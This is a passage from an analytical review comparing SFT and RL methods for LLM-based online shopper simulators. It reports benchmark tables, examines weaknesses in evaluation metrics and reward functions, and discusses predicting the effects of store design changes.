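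Researchers instead compare groups of sessions. One measure uses transitions, which are pairs of consecutive action types such as a search followed by a click. It compares how common each transition is in real sessions ($P$) and simulated ones ($Q$) through the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

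The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. With base-2 logarithms, its maximum is 1, or 100 on a percentage scale. Suppose real sessions consist of 50% search-to-click, 30% click-to-click and 20% click-to-leave transitions, and the simulated shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The divergence is then about 4.6 on the percentage scale.

Tang and colleagues warn that this measure can miss a simulator that does everything twice as often as people do, because it uses only proportions. The session-length error detects this by measuring how many steps too long or too short the simulated sessions are. The purchase-rate error is the difference between the shares of real and simulated sessions that end in a purchase.

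### ShopMind's repeat of Shop-R1 and Customer-R1

*ShopMind*, from November 2026, compares several training methods on both logged histories and whole sessions. These are the results for single steps, where purchase F1 measures how well the model recognizes that a shopper is about to buy:

| Method | ShopCART, exact match | ShopCART, purchase F1 | OPeRA, exact match | OPeRA, purchase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
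| SFT on actions | 20.83% | 35.46% | 29.38% | 20.69% |
| SFT with rationales | 15.14% | 59.70% | 33.04% | 52.05% |
| Shop-R1 | 16.45% | 60.61% | 37.18% | 52.74% |
| Customer-R1 | 28.02% | 0% | 27.82% | 0% |

On ShopCART, a program that always answered `terminate` would get the same score as Customer-R1, which seems to be the best of the four methods. The published scores imply that 322 of the 357 test sessions end with the shopper leaving, so the program would be right on 322 of the 1,149 scored steps, or 28.02%. Its F1 for departures would be 94.85%, the same as reported for Customer-R1. The other three methods did worse than this program would.

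*ShopMind* uses the dataset's official split into training and test sessions, so Lu and colleagues may have tested on the same 357 sessions in the original ShopCART study. If they did, the same count implies that always answering `terminate` would score at least 26% on their session-averaged measure, compared with 17.26% for their best model.

Neither RL method matched its original accuracy when rerun. Shop-R1 fell from 27.72% to 16.45% on ShopCART, though on a different test sample. One likely reason is that the rerun left the contents of earlier pages out of the input. Zhang and colleagues got 14.74% when they left them out. Customer-R1 fell from 39.58% to 27.82% on OPeRA, with 902 test steps in both studies. The rerun again omitted the contents of earlier pages and used about half as much context. Either the rerun failed to reproduce the method properly, or the method is sensitive to such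 changes.

For whole sessions, each model started from the initial page and user information and acted alone until it ended the session. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Transition JS: ShopCART | OPeRA | Taobao | Purchase-rate error: ShopCART | OPeRA | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51.73 | 38.06 | 44.82 | 48.18 | 31.11 | 27.64 |
| SFT on actions | 23.84 | 18.05 | 17.83 | 6.37 | 43.33 | 12.77 |
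| SFT with rationales | 33.05 | 14.45 | 20.31 | 1.40 | 15.56 | 10.42 |
| Shop-R1 | 32.25 | 15.82 | 27.14 | 1.68 | 9.74 | 3.92 |
| Customer-R1 | 50.66 | 25.68 | 31.77 | 9.80 | 14.83 | 7.13 |
| ShopMind's agent | 16.84 | 10.92 | 12.18 | 0.21 | 3.71 | 2.84 |

SFT on actions produced more realistic transitions than Shop-R1 on ShopCART and Taobao, while Shop-R1 did better on OPeRA. But these comparisons mix the effect of RL with that of rationales, because Shop-R1 presumably started from the model trained with rationales. Compared with that model, Shop-R1's transitions were about as realistic on ShopCART (32.25 versus 33.05) and OPeRA (15.82 versus 14.45) and clearly less realistic on Taobao, but its purchase rate was closer to the real one on OPeRA and Taobao.

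Customer-R1 again looks better than it is on session length, apparently because it leaves almost immediately. Its length error on ShopCART was 2.21 steps, compared with 2.64 for SFT on actions and 4.14 for Shop-R1. Real sessions there average 3.22 steps after the first, so a shopper who always left at the first opportunity would have an error of 2.22. Customer-R1's purchase-rate error of 9.80 also equals the real purchase rate, as it would if the model never bought anything.

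Two reduced versions of ShopMind's agent show that single-step accuracy is only loosely related to how realistic whole sessions are. The version without the two-step look-ahead got 50.84% of Taobao actions exactly right and had a transition divergence of 22.63. The version without the check that actions suit the individual user got almost the same share right, 50.96%, but its divergence was only 13.86. Looking ahead more than two steps didn't help further, perhaps because errors in the imagined pages also accumulate.

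The comparison also casts doubt on how much the trained models use a shopper's profile. Swapping profiles between OPeRA users brought the mix of actions from SFT, Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 slightly closer to each real user's mix. In the original Customer-R1 study, swapping personas had sharply reduced accuracy.

This evidence has several limitations. *ShopMind* ran the baselines itself, and the rival method it proposes came out best on every whole-session measure. The paper says each baseline kept the model from its original study, so Shop-R1 may have had a smaller model than the SFT versions. It doesn't explain where the simulation got its pages when a model departed from the log. The OPeRA test has only 90 sessions, so one session changes the purchase rate by 1.1 percentage points.

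Some of the numbers don't fit the stated test sets either. SFT's 20.83% on ShopCART isn't a whole number of correct answers out of 1,149, since 239 would be 20.80% and 240 would be 20.89%. Shop-R1's 37.18% on OPeRA isn't a whole number out of 902 steps, although most of the other accuracies fit. These figures may be averages over several runs or contain mistakes. It is also odd that Customer-R1 never correctly predicted a purchase from a logged history on OPeRA, where about 56% of the real test sessions end in one, yet its purchase rate when it ran freely was within 15 points of the real rate.

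### RL on whole simulated sessions

Tang and colleagues provide a second repeat test and also train with RL on complete sessions. They used logs from the recommendation feed of a shopping app to reconstruct which products each user saw and how the pages looked. An agent can therefore take any available action and see the resulting page. All the trained models in their main comparison have 2 billion parameters, and sessions stop after 20 steps. RecVerse is their own simulator, which keeps written notes about the session and the user's preferences:

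| | Average steps | Clicks per 100 products shown | Cart additions per 100 clicks | Purchases per 100 clicks | Category overlap with the real user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 13.47 | 9.08 | 15.93 | 13.54 | — |
| Shop-R1 | 19.79 | 3.21 | 3.85 | 1.97 | 7.87% |
| Customer-R1 | 19.92 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 0.59 | 11.74% |
| RecVerse, text, SFT | 13.81 | 3.25 | 9.80 | 4.57 | 19.03% |
| RecVerse, text, session RL | 15.61 | 4.70 | 10.98 | 7.59 | 24.38% |
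| RecVerse, screenshots, SFT | 15.29 | 5.70 | 14.07 | 5.46 | 30.00% |
| RecVerse, screenshots, session RL | 16.25 | 7.78 | 19.99 | 4.87 | 32.64% |

Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 rarely left before the 20-step limit. They averaged 19.79 and 19.92 steps, so at least 79% and 92% of their sessions, respectively, ran to the limit. But on ShopCART, Customer-R1 seems to have left almost immediately. Rewarding each step separately could produce both results. Leaving was the right answer at 28% of the ShopCART test steps, while real sessions in Tang and colleagues' data end only about once in 13 steps. Other differences between the studies may also have contributed, and a baseline that was prompted rather than trained also averaged 19.78 steps.

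The RecVerse rows compare SFT with RL on whole sessions more directly. In the text version, RL brought the rates of clicking, adding to the cart and buying closer to those of real users, but made sessions too long. In the screenshot version, RL improved the click rate but moved the other two rates and the session length further from the real values. In both versions, the simulated users chose products in more suitable categories after RL. As in the single-step studies, the RL models had more training than the SFT models.

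The reward may explain some of the distortion. One part compares how often the simulated and real users took each type of action, such as clicking or buying:

$$R_{\text{macro}} = -\sum_a \frac{|N_a^{\text{sim}} - N_a^{\text{real}}|}{N_a^{\text{real}} + 0.1}.$$

If the real user bought nothing, the penalty for one simulated purchase is $1/0.1 = 10$ points. If the real user bought one item, the penalty for not buying is only $1/1.1 \approx 0.9$ points. On its own, this part would therefore reward buying only when the user was more than 92% likely to buy. It scores a whole session, but it compares the model with one recorded person, so it doesn't teach the model how often people buy.

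A second part of the reward counteracts the first by adding points for each action on a product in a suitable category, with purchases worth ten times as much as clicks. The main experiment multiplies the total by 1,000. As written, every extra click in a suitable category adds to the reward, and the first part's penalty is too small to matter much. This could be why a larger multiplier improved the choice of products but made the session length less realistic.

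Annotators could still usually tell simulated sessions from real ones. They judged the real session more realistic than RecVerse's 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulator. For the simulator from *See, Think, Act*, which was trained with step-level RL, the figure was 98%. The two simulators also differ in memory and other design choices, so session-level RL may explain only part of the improvement.

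### Predicting the effect of a new design

A company may care more about whether a simulator predicts how customers will react to a change than about whether its sessions are realistic. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction at the e-commerce company Shopify. The researchers chose 20 shops that had changed their visual design and had measurable changes in how often customers added products to the cart. Prompted agents, with goals and profiles based on each shop's traffic, then browsed the old and new versions in a live browser. The researchers compared the direction and size of the simulated change with the real one.

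Such a test needs many simulated visits. When the researchers ran the same settings twice with samples of 50 agents, the two runs showed the same direction of change in about 51% of shops, no better than chance. With samples of 700 agents, they did so in about 73%.

Castelo and colleagues did not train their agents with SFT or RL, but the same test could compare the two methods. Researchers could train one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL on the same sessions, let both browse the old and new designs, and check which one better predicts the real change in people's behavior. A model that always takes the most common action would probably do badly, because it would miss most changes in how often people do other things.
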